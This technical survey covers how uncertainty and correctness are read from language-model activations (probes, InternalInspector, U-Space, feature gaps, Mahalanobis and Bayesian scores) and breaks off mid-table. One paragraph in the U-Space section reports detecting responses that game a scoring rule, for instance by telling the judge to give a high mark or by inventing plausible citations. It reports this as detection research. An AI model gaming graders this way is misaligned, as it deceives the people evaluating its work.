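The truth of a statement and a model's confidence in its own answer are different targets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. A probe trained on truth labels learns to predict whether a statement is true, which need not match what the model has learned. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, so a popular myth could count as true.

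The false statements also come from different sources. Researchers usually produce them by filling a template with the wrong word, whereas a model's own errors are claims to which it assigned enough probability to generate them. Suppose a truth direction gives +1 to claims that fit what the model has learned and −1 to those that do not. Most template errors would score −1, but a confident error in the model's own answer would score +1, the same as a right answer. A high AUROC on prepared statements therefore does not establish that the direction can detect the model's confident errors.

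Prepared answers can also make the task too easy. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, and attributes it to the test's design, in which the model reads supplied answers instead of writing its own.

Cho and colleagues use "confidence" for a model's internal representation of correctness, but they also label answers that were supplied to the model. They found that probes trained on measures of entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA's misconception questions. Predicting entropy and predicting correctness can therefore require different directions in the same activations.

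### InternalInspector

A nonlinear map can combine activations in ways that no projection can. In *InternalInspector I²*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn states from all of a model's layers into a short vector. They recorded each layer's activation, attention output and feed-forward output at the last input token, which for Llama 2 7B gives 32 layers × 4,096 dimensions × 3 vectors = 393,216 numbers.

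An encoder compresses these numbers into an embedding z, and a small classifier turns z into a confidence. One version of the encoder is ResNet18, an image network that treats layers and entries like the rows and columns of a picture. The standard ResNet18 produces 512 numbers before its classification layer, but Beigi and colleagues do not state the length of z. The other version is a transformer that works with vectors of 768 numbers.

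The training loss has two parts. The contrastive part pulls together cases with the same correctness label and pushes apart those with different labels:

L(contrast) = −Σ ln [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ]

z⁺ is the embedding of a randomly chosen case with the same label as z. The inner sum runs over the embeddings z⁻ of several cases with the other label, and τ is now a constant that controls how strongly differences between the dot products count. With τ = 1 and two opposite cases, one case contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if all three dot products are 1. If training raises z·z⁺ to 2 and lowers the other two products to 0 and −1, the contribution falls to about −1.69.

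The other part is the usual cross-entropy between the estimated confidence ĉ and the label c, which is 1 for a right answer:

L(class) = −(1/M) Σ [ c ln ĉ + (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ) ]

where M is the number of training cases. The total loss is the sum of the two parts.

The following table shows how accurately each method judges Llama 2 7B's answers right or wrong at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The comparison classifier follows Azaria and Mitchell's design and uses only the final hidden state. CommonsenseQA contains everyday reasoning questions, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions.

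| Dataset | Classifier on final state | ResNet18 without contrastive loss | ResNet18 with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.596 | 0.627 | 0.751 |
| MMLU | 0.606 | 0.641 | 0.815 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.575 | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| BoolQ | 0.591 | 0.618 | 0.812 |
| SQuAD | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.807 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.609 | 0.615 | 0.791 |

Without the contrastive loss, the encoder beat the simpler classifier by at most 0.043, despite having about 96 times as many inputs, so nearly all the improvement depended on the loss. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is also a weak measure for comparing methods. Assigning every answer to the more common class gives an accuracy of at least 0.5, yet asking the model to judge its own answers scored between 0.282 and 0.374. Such low accuracy may reflect a badly placed threshold or a reversed score. Beigi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to between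 0.539 and 0.619 on types of task absent from training.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Grounded or Guessing?*, which tested InternalInspector on five models that answer questions about images. They trained the detectors on one set of visual questions and tested them on that set and six others. InternalInspector's average AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary small neural network on a single final-layer activation. InternalInspector did better on two models and worse on three, though its average calibration was slightly better. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler network, because the researchers tuned its architecture but kept InternalInspector's published design.

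Khanmohammadi and colleagues use contrast differently in their own method. During training, they run each question twice, once with its image and once with a black rectangle. For questions that the model answered correctly, the loss penalises the probe unless its confidence is higher with the real image by a set margin. Removing this penalty lowered the method's average AUROC from 0.786 to 0.753. Scoring a new answer takes a single pass, without the black image.

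### Reading the activations or solving the task

A flexible encoder may learn to work out the answer itself. Suppose a language model treats the false claim that 17 × 24 = 418 as true, and its activations represent the three numbers. An encoder trained on enough multiplication problems could learn to multiply and flag the error. Its score would be accurate but would reflect the encoder's arithmetic rather than any uncertainty in the model. A linear probe can't multiply two entries of an activation, so it depends much more on what the model has already computed.

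Beigi and colleagues offer a proof that internal states contain information about correctness beyond what the question and answer provide. The proof assumes that, for a given question, the states carry more information about the true answer than the model's output does. But if the weights are fixed, the question completely determines the states at its last token. Once the question is known, those states can add no information in this formal sense, so the assumption cannot give a positive bound. Activations can still make information easier to extract, though an encoder with unlimited data and capacity could in principle learn the same information from the text alone.

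Someone who only wants to catch errors may not need to know whether the language model or the encoder identifies them. The difference matters if the score is supposed to measure the model's own confidence, or if the encoder has learned to solve only the tasks in its training set. One check is to train the same encoder on the embedding vectors of all the tokens, which carry the text but none of the model's later computation. If this encoder predicts errors equally well, the signal does not depend on that computation. Another check is to use control tasks with random labels.

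Lee and colleagues found no benefit from extra flexibility in their experiments, where regularised logistic regression matched or beat 12 alternative designs. They used supplied answers and datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 examples. They also cite work in which nonlinear probes did better than linear ones on text that models wrote themselves, and suggest that the difference in setting explains the disagreement.

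## Subspaces whose coordinates have a stated meaning

The subspaces described so far were derived from variance, singular values or correctness labels, and any meaning was attached afterwards, as with HARP's "semantic" and "reasoning" subspaces. Other methods start with a meaning and build the subspace to fit it. The resulting subspaces are called interpretable or semantic, but those words can refer to three different properties.

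An axis can represent a named concept, such as ambiguity. Showing this requires inputs labelled for the concept, and the coordinate has to identify them better than the coordinates of related concepts do. If an "ambiguity" coordinate rises as much for questions with missing data as for ambiguous ones, "uncertainty" would be a better name for it. Bürger and colleagues ran this kind of test when they applied their truth directions to negated statements.

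Distances between points in a subspace can be meaningful even if the axes are not. Nearby points then represent answers with similar meanings, and rotating the axes would lose no information. This interpretation requires evidence that the distances agree with an independent judgement of whether two answers mean the same thing.

Finally, an axis may only predict correctness. A high AUROC on new questions is enough to establish that it predicts correctness, but doesn't show what the axis represents, because an axis that tracked question length could also have a high AUROC.

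### U-Space: four axes built from words

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) build axes for four concepts in *U-Space*: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They start with 61 words that mark uncertainty and 348 that mark certainty, from two published lists. A sentence-embedding model compares each word with a one-line definition of each concept and assigns it to the best match. For example, it assigns "unclear" and "puzzling" to ambiguity, "unknown" and "unexplained" to incompleteness, "contradictory" to conflicting evidence, and "doubtful" to general uncertainty. The certainty words are a looser collection, which includes "dignified" and "yep" as well as "unquestionably".

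Each word that forms a single token has its own vector w in the unembedding matrix, but w applies to the final hidden state, and U-Space reads activations two-thirds of the way through the model. To carry w back to that layer, Braun and colleagues use the J-lens, a technique from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues. It relies on an average Jacobian J, a d × d matrix that describes how a small change in an activation at the chosen layer changes the final-layer states, averaged over many texts and positions. The word's direction at the chosen layer is

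g = Jᵀ diag(γ) w

where γ holds the scale factors of the final normalisation. A small step along g raises the word's logit faster, on average, than an equally small step in any other direction. Estimating J takes ordinary text and no labels. For one model, Braun and colleagues used 100 passages from Wikipedia.

For each concept they average the directions of its uncertainty words, do the same for its certainty words, and subtract:

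b = μ(uncertain) − μ(certain)

with every vector rescaled to length 1 along the way. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of words have in common. The four vectors b are not at right angles to one another, so a last step replaces them with four that are. If B has the vectors b as its columns, the new axes are the columns of

U = B (BᵀB)^(−1/2)

This formula treats all the vectors alike, but it changes what the axes mean. Suppose there are only two concepts, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6. The formula rotates each direction about 18 degrees away from the other. Each resulting axis has a cosine of 0.95 with its own concept's direction and 0.32 with the other's, so moving an activation along the first concept's direction raises the second coordinate by a third as much as the first.

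### From four coordinates to one score

To score an activation h, Braun and colleagues rescale it to length 1 and project it, which gives α = Uᵀh/‖h‖. They then rescale α itself to length 1, double it, and pass each coordinate through the softplus function:

s = ln(1 + exp(2α/‖α‖))

The alignment A is the length of s. Softplus turns negative coordinates into small positive numbers, so a large ambiguity coordinate still raises A when the coordinate for conflicting evidence is negative. A state with equal positive coordinates for all four concepts has A = 2.63, one that points along a single axis has 2.44, and one with equal negative coordinates has 0.63. Because α is rescaled, A does not depend on how much of the activation lies in the subspace. For example, coordinates of 0.001 on every axis give the same A as coordinates of 0.1.

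The uncertainty score multiplies A by the token entropy:

S = A × average entropy over the reasoning tokens

The models here write out their reasoning before they answer. A comes from the token that marks the end of the reasoning. With an average entropy of 0.4 nats, S would be 1.05 for the state that leans towards all four concepts and 0.25 for the one that leans away from them.

Braun and colleagues tested the score on three open reasoning models and four question sets, with 1,000 questions from each. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.8 in the median, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686. They therefore also sorted responses into ten groups of similar length and averaged the AUROC within groups:

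| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of response | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Alignment A alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| A × average entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The combined score has the highest AUROC for all three models. It leads plain entropy by about 0.02 for two models and 0.057 for Magistral, though part of the lead may arise because plain entropy also covers the answer tokens. The lead is less consistent when responses of all lengths are compared together. For Magistral, the combined score then has an AUROC of 0.657, below both A alone (0.685) and response length (0.678).

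The score captures more than the number of uncertainty words in the reasoning. Counting those words predicted errors much less well, and 77% of Gemma's responses had none in their reasoning. On those responses the combined score had an AUROC of 0.686, about the same as on all responses. So the subspace helps predict correctness without correctness labels. It is less clear whether using four concepts helps, because Braun and colleagues do not report a version with one direction built from all the words.

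### Do the four axes mean what their names say?

Braun and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence, one of which is a set of annotated examples. They asked Qwen3.5 whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The tokens about what Shakespeare never specifies read mostly as incompleteness, which makes sense, but the word "play" reads as ambiguity and the closing "her" as general uncertainty, and it is hard to see why. Rescaling α makes such readings hard to avoid because it gives every token some mixture of the four concepts, even where the model has no doubt.

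In a more systematic experiment, Braun and colleagues used 12 pairs of prompts per concept. In one pair for ambiguity, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64, and the van loaded to three-quarters of capacity is called "it" in one prompt and "the morning van" in the other. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions across the pairs and looked up the words with the most similar directions. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth among 248,320 vocabulary items. For incompleteness, the top words were about being unable to do something, and many were Chinese. For random directions, the top results were fragments of code and mixed scripts.

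This is good evidence that Qwen3.5 represents differences of these kinds, but it concerns directions taken from prompts, not the axes built from word lists. The prompt directions also overlap a lot. Those for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence have cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, and "controversial" appears in the lists for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The pairs for general uncertainty seem to capture something different. One includes a question about a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms instead of 4, which is implausible but leaves no doubt about the answer.

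Adding one of the axes to Qwen3.5's activations on a prompt could make it hesitate even on simple questions, so the axes causally influence what the model writes. But the published results are individual examples, which don't establish that the ambiguity axis produces doubts about ambiguity more often than the other three axes do.

A labelled comparison between the four axes is missing, though the same paper contains one for emotions. Braun and colleagues built axes for anger, sadness, fear and general negative feeling from hand-picked words, then applied them to 1,262 comments that people had labelled as negative. The anger axis identified the angry comments with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.574 for the general axis. The figures were 0.670 and 0.430 for sadness, and 0.764 and 0.603 for fear. The construction can thus produce axes that are specific to a concept, but this has not yet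 been shown for the uncertainty concepts.

An axis can predict a label well and still measure something other than what the label describes. In another experiment, Braun and colleagues built an axis from responses that game a task's stated scoring rule, for example by telling the judge to give a high mark. The axis separated new responses of this kind from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.902 to 0.926. But the words closest to it were "joke", "bizarre" and "grotesque", and it did worst on cheats that read like normal text, such as plausible invented citations. They conclude that the axis picks up absurdity and pretence rather than an intention to cheat.

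### Feature gaps: the derivation

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, try to derive a small set of named coordinates from a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Let P\* be the true distribution of the next token and P the model's. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

−Σ P\*(v) ln P(v) = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

The entropy H(P\*) is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which measures how far the model is from the truth, is the epistemic part. In the earlier example, where one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a total of 0.76, of which 0.61 is aleatoric and 0.15 epistemic.

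Nobody knows P\*, so Bakman and colleagues replace it with the output of an ideal model, which is the same model with the same weights given the best possible prompt. This is a strong assumption, because a single prompt has to serve all inputs and cannot contain every fact the model failed to learn. They cite a theorem that for any computable function, some transformer and prompt compute it, but the theorem doesn't show that a particular trained model has such a prompt. The assumption is easier to accept for the task they chose, in which a supplied passage already contains the answer.

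Let h and h\* be the last hidden states of the actual and the ideal model. Both use the same unembedding matrix W, so their logits differ by W(h\* − h). The divergence is the sum of two terms, an average of these differences and a change in the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Neither can exceed the length of W(h\* − h), which gives

KL ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h\* − h‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Since ‖W‖ is fixed, Bakman and colleagues argue that the distance between the states is all one needs in order to rank answers. An upper bound doesn't justify that. Suppose the largest singular value is 10 and h\* differs from h by a step of length 1 along a direction with a singular value of 0.1. The bound is 20, but the logits change by a vector of length 0.1, so the divergence is at most 0.2. A smaller distance along a strong direction could involve far more uncertainty.

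The next step writes both states as sums over the same feature directions, h = Σ α(i)v(i) and h\* = Σ β(i)v(i), so that

‖h\* − h‖ = ‖Σ (β(i) − α(i)) v(i)‖

This is exact as long as the directions span the whole space. Bakman and colleagues then keep only three directions, which they call context reliance (using the passage instead of memory), context comprehension (extracting the relevant information from the passage) and honesty. They hypothesize that these three account for most of the gap.

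### The weakest step

The ideal coefficients β(i) are still unknown. Bakman and colleagues set

β(i) = w(i) α(i)

and fit the three weights w(i) to correctness labels. Each gap becomes (w(i) − 1)α(i), a constant multiple of the model's own coordinate. The ideal model has disappeared from the formula, and what remains is a linear probe with three inputs.

The substitution can even reverse the order of the gaps. Suppose the ideal model always has a context-reliance coordinate of 10, and the actual model has 9 on one question and 2 on another. The true gaps are 1 and 8. With w = 1.2 the formula gives 1.8 and 0.4, so the question on which the model nearly ignores the passage appears safer. Fitting can restore the order by choosing w = 0.5, which gives −4.5 and −1, but then the labels determine the sign and the result is no longer a distance. If the score predicts errors, it does so because of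 the choice of directions and the training data, and the bound gives no additional reason to trust it.

### How the three features perform

To find the context-reliance feature, Bakman and colleagues run the same question and answer twice, once with an instruction such as "look at the context" and once with one such as "use your own knowledge", and subtract the activations. The feature is the first principal direction of these differences. The honesty feature comes from contrasting "be honest" with "be a liar", and the comprehension feature from contrasting the passage with and without the right answer appended. Bakman and colleagues use 256 labelled examples to extract the features, choose a layer for each and fit the weights. Scoring a new answer then takes only three dot products with its average activations.

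They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia passages and long stories. The AUROC ranged from 0.651 to 0.780 and was higher than that of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on the same amount of labelled data, in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The choice of directions matters. The three features beat three random directions in all nine cases, and the mean-shift direction in eight, on a measure of how much accuracy improves when one rejects the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 on this measure is no better than random rejection, and 1 is perfect.

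There is less evidence that the coordinates measure what they are named for. If a coordinate measures reliance on the passage, it should help wherever answers depend on the passage. By itself, the context-reliance feature scored 0.607 on that measure for Mistral on scientific papers but −0.169 for Llama on stories, where it was worse than random. Bakman and colleagues attribute such variation to the small number of examples. The contrasts can also be interpreted in other ways. Appending the answer to the passage may help the model comprehend it, but it also puts the answer's exact words in the prompt. One direct test would be to check whether the context-reliance coordinate distinguishes between answers taken from the passage and answers taken from memory when the two conflict.

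### An ambiguity direction for medical questions

An ambiguity axis can also be learned from questions labelled as clear or ambiguous. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the question's last token to distinguish the two versions. Across four models and three question sets, one of which was not used in training, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.887 to nearly 1. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of at most 0.619 on the same task.

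These figures measure how well the probe detects vague questions, not wrong answers. It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from ambiguity. In the published example, the clear version describes a 23-year-old woman at 22 weeks of pregnancy and lists her temperature, blood pressure, pulse and other findings. The vague version is three short sentences in everyday language. A probe that responded to length, numbers or clinical vocabulary would separate the two just as well. Two people checked 200 rewritten questions and accepted 96% as ambiguous, which supports the labels but doesn't remove the other differences. Pairs that differ by only a word or two, like the two vans, would be a much harder test.

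The label is also broad, because the rewriting could omit details, blur the wording or introduce a mild contradiction. In U-Space, omissions would count as incompleteness and contradictions as conflicting evidence, so the other study's single direction covers what U-Space divides among three axes.

The medical study then used the probe to decide when to ask the user for clarification, simulating this by replacing each flagged question with its clear version. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 17.5 percentage points. But all the questions were vague, so a detector that flagged everything would have led to at least as many replacements. The experiment shows that clear questions get better answers and that the probe catches many vague ones, but it does not test how often the probe would trigger a request for clarification when a question was already clear.

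### Semantic Self-Distillation

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one activation to predict where a model's answers would fall in a space of meanings, without trying to name axes.

The training targets are answer embeddings. For each of 4,000 questions, the language model writes 32 answers, and a separate embedding model turns each into a vector of 128 numbers. PCA then reduces these to 16. The input is the activation h at the last token of the question, from one layer and at full length, so the 16 dimensions describe the answers and not the activation. A small network maps h to a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters:

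q(z | h) = Σ π(k) N(z; μ(k), σ(k)²), with the sum over k from 1 to K

π(k) is the weight of cluster k, μ(k) is its centre, and σ(k) is its width along each of the 16 axes. The network computes all three from h. Training maximises the average of ln q over the sampled answers. After training, the network computes q from a single activation, without sampling any answers.

Its uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of order 2:

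H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz

The integral is large when the probability is concentrated in a small region. It has an exact formula for a mixture of this kind. In one dimension, H₂ is 1.27 for a single cluster with a width of 1 and 1.96 for two equal clusters of that width that are far apart. The difference is ln 2, or 0.69, which is also the semantic entropy of two equally likely meanings. Unlike semantic entropy, H₂ rises as each cluster gets wider.

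Phillips and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on questions from MMLU that make sense without their answer options. The average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was as follows:

| Score | Needed for a new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 sampled answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of sampled answer embeddings | 32 sampled answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
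| Probe trained on correctness | one activation | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | one activation | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | one activation | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The network does about as well as the sampled spread it was trained to match, with a fraction of the compute. It predicts errors less well than both probes, which each output a single number, so predicting a whole distribution does not improve the ranking of questions.

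One can also score a particular answer by embedding it as z′ and computing ln q(z′ | h), which measures how well the answer fits the predicted distribution. Unlike the entropy, this density can differ between two answers to the same question. Phillips and colleagues use it to detect answers that don't belong to the question and to choose between answer options. A high density means only that the model tends to give such answers, so an error the model makes consistently would also get a high density.

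The space has a meaning because the embedding model is supposed to place texts with similar meanings close together. PCA then keeps the directions in which the answers differ most, and these directions don't need to mean anything individually. The table gives partial evidence of how well distances in the space reflect meaning. Semantic entropy and the spread of embeddings both use sampled answers. They differ mainly in how they compare them, since semantic entropy checks whether answers imply each other and the spread of embeddings measures the distances between them. On TriviaQA, the spread of embeddings has an AUROC 0.105 lower than semantic entropy. Distances probably miss some distinctions that decide whether a short factual answer is right, because answers that give dates a year apart can be very similar sentences.

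### Embeddings without activations

Other methods apply PCA to embeddings of sampled texts and never read an activation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, measure the spread of such embeddings by the volume they enclose. To judge whether a question is ambiguous, they have a language model paraphrase it 20 times. To judge an answer, they sample several answers instead. They embed the texts, rescale the vectors to length 1, reduce them with PCA and place them in the columns of a matrix V. The score is

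ln det(VᵀV + εI)

where det is the determinant and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰. Without ε, the determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 have a determinant of 0.02 and a score of −3.9. With a cosine of 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 and the score is −0.3. The constant is necessary because the volume is zero whenever two texts have the same embedding, or when PCA keeps fewer dimensions than there are texts.

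In Semantic Volume, as in Semantic Self-Distillation, distances are meant to represent meaning and the axes have no names. Unlike Semantic Self-Distillation, Semantic Volume needs a new set of texts for each question, but it works with models whose weights are not public. Its score also depends on the model that writes the paraphrases, which can be different from the model that answers the question.

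On CLAMBER, a set of about 3,000 questions of which half are ambiguous, Semantic Volume classified 58.0% correctly. The best alternative, ChatGPT with step-by-step prompting, reached 57.3%. Semantic Volume's F1 score, which combines the share of ambiguous questions found with the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous, was 0.691. Calling every question ambiguous would give 0.667. CLAMBER includes unfamiliar names, words with several meanings and missing context, and no method in the comparison did much better than guessing. The medical probe's near-perfect results come from different data and a different measure, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that its rewritten questions were unusually easy to recognise.

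## Turning coordinates into an uncertainty score

A projection gives the position of an activation. Turning that position into an uncertainty score takes a further rule, and different sensible rules can give the same position different scores.

Suppose a projection has two coordinates and eight answers are labeled correct or incorrect. The correct answers lie at (−3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), with an average of (−1, 0). The incorrect ones lie at (−1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (1, −2), with an average of (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 2 and are uncorrelated. We want to score three new answers. A typical one lies at (−1, 0), the average of the correct answers. A remote one lies at (−6, 0), far from all the training data but well into the correct side. A borderline one lies at (0, 0), among the training data but halfway between the class averages.

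| Rule | Typical | Remote | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the boundary, as a chance of error | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance from the right answers | 0 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian regression, chance of error | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian regression, standard deviation | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Spread of sampled answers | −7.8 | −7.8 | −1.4 |

Higher values mean more uncertainty in every row. Of the three answers, the remote one has the lowest uncertainty by the boundary rule and the highest by Mahalanobis distance.

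### Distance from a boundary

A linear probe scores an activation by its signed distance from the boundary between the classes. In the example, Fisher's discriminant gives the weights (1, 0), so the boundary is the line z₁ = 0, where z₁ is the first coordinate, and a point's chance of error is σ(z₁). Using the logistic function σ means assuming that the evidence grows at the same rate at any distance from the boundary. The data don't support this assumption at z₁ = −6, because no training answer has a first coordinate below −3.

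The boundary can also separate two possible answers instead of right answers from wrong ones. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models to name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression on the activations of correctly labelled comments, averaged over tokens. When a model confused two emotions, its activation tended to lie much closer to the boundary between them than the activations of correctly labelled comments. A small distance from this boundary therefore signals uncertainty on either side, whereas a correctness probe's score depends on which side the activation is on.

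A further logistic regression turned the distances at all layers into a chance that the model's label was right:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the more common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.813 | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.871 | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.822 | 80.1% | 75.6% |

The Mistral baseline doesn't match the published counts of 5,254 right labels and 15,216 wrong ones, which imply a baseline of 74.3%. More seriously, when a label is wrong, Choi and Weber use the true emotion to choose which boundary to measure from. A detector in use wouldn't have the true emotion, so it couldn't choose the boundary this way. The results show that the activations contain information about the model's confusions, but probably overstate how well one could detect errors on new comments.

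### Distance from known data

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation is compared with a reference set. If the set has average μ and covariance matrix C, the squared distance is

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse covariance gives less weight to differences along directions in which the reference data vary a lot. With the four right answers as the reference, C is 2 times the identity matrix, so the remote answer has D² = 5²/2 = 12.5. A point at (4, 0), deep on the "wrong" side, is equally far from the average and also scores 12.5, because the distance measures unfamiliarity, which is only sometimes a sign of error.

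A relative version of the score subtracts the answer's distance to a broader background set. If the background is all eight training answers, its average is (0, 0) and the first coordinate has variance 3. The remote answer's score falls to 12.5 − 12 = 0.5, while the score at (4, 0) is 12.5 − 5.3 = 7.2. In this example, the subtraction restores the difference between the two sides, but the remote answer no longer scores as more uncertain than the borderline one.

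In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) compute such a distance for each token in a generated answer and then average the distances. Earlier methods averaged the answer's activations first and then computed one distance. In their tests, these earlier methods mostly ranked answers no better than chance. Averaging the activations first can hide unusual tokens, because two that lie far from μ on opposite sides cancel out.

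Their reference set contains only tokens from answers that were right or met a quality threshold, so the method needs labels. On two datasets, this selection raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. As with the rejection measure used for feature gaps, 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Each layer has its own μ and C, which gives 32 average distances per answer for Llama 3.1 8B. Distances from different layers can be highly correlated, so PCA reduces them to ten numbers, and a linear regression combines these into a score. The regression is trained on answers outside the reference set, because tokens used to estimate C would have misleadingly small distances. PCA reduces only the distances, not the activations, and the distances are computed from the full activation vectors.

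The evaluation covered eleven datasets, including summarization, factual questions and mathematics. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B on four of them.

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.171 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.112 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
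| Relative distances | 0.251 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Relative distances and probability | 0.353 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

Over all eleven datasets, the combination in the last row had an average rank of 2.94, the best of 14 methods, compared with 5.50 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The benefit of including the distances varies widely between datasets. On TriviaQA they add almost nothing to the answer's probability, while on MMLU the two measures together do far better than either alone. This may be because they detect different hard cases, since borderline answers have a low probability and remote ones have a large distance. The method adds 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, compared with at least 315% for methods that sample several answers.

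Such rankings may not hold for other tasks or models. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distances, on four tasks and three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially between tasks and models.

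### Why the covariance needs fewer dimensions

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it is most sensitive to the directions with the smallest estimated variance, which are also the ones that a limited sample estimates worst. Once their mean is subtracted, 1,000 activations with d = 4,096 span at most 999 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,097, so C has no inverse.

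Variance estimates can still be inaccurate when there are more activations than dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many activations as dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance will be near (1 − √0.5)² = 0.09 and the largest near (1 + √0.5)² = 2.91. The distance would then weight a step along one direction 34 times as heavily as an equal step along another, although both steps are equally common. With 1,000 activations projected onto 50 fixed directions, the estimates range only from about 0.60 to 1.50.

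*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) therefore offers PCA as an optional step before Mahalanobis distance, keeping enough components to explain at least 95% of the variance. This again discards low-variance directions, so an activation that differs from the reference set only along one of them will be scored as typical. Shrinkage, as in the regularised version of Fisher's discriminant, keeps these directions but reduces their weight. Using tokens instead of whole answers also helps by providing many more activations, although tokens from the same answer are not independent.

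### Bayesian linear models

Ordinary regression finds one set of weights. Bayesian linear regression finds a distribution over weights, which stays wide in directions that the training data barely cover. Let X hold the training inputs as rows and y their targets. If the noise has variance s² and each weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance r², then the weights have covariance Q and mean m:

Q = (XᵀX/s² + I/r²)⁻¹

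m = QXᵀy/s²

The prediction for a new point z has mean m·z and variance zᵀQz + s². The term zᵀQz grows as z moves away from the origin, and fastest in directions with little data.

In the eight-answer example, let the target be −1 for right answers and +1 for wrong ones, with s² = r² = 1. Then Q has 1/25 and 1/17 on its diagonal and m = (0.32, 0). The remote answer's prediction has a mean of −1.92 and a variance of 36/25 + 1 = 2.44. If a value above zero counts as wrong, this answer has an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.2% under the boundary rule. Moving the answer further left never brings that chance below 5.5%, because the magnitude of the mean and the standard deviation eventually grow in proportion. The Bayesian rule makes the remote answer less certain but still ranks it as the least likely of the three to be wrong. Using the standard deviation alone would rank the borderline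 answer as the most certain, because its standard deviation is the smallest.

This spread reflects uncertainty about the probe's weights. More labelled answers would reduce it even if the language model stayed the same.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use Bayesian regressions less directly. Each regression predicts how much one entry of the activation will change from one layer to the next. Its inputs are 16 coordinates that SVD extracts from the earlier layer's activation. One set of regressions learns from questions the model answered correctly and another from questions it got wrong. For a new answer, the method computes

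ln [ p(change | right) / p(change | wrong) ]

Suppose an entry rises by 1.0. The "right" regression predicts a rise of 0.2 and the "wrong" one a rise of 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log ratio is −1.26, which favours "wrong". If both standard deviations were 1, it would be only −0.32. The method keeps the 100 most informative features across all entries and layers and combines them with a sparse logistic regression.

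On MMLU, Dakhmouche and colleagues combined several sets of features with the probability of the chosen answer letter. The AUROC values were as follows:

| Features | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 8B | SmolLM3 3B |
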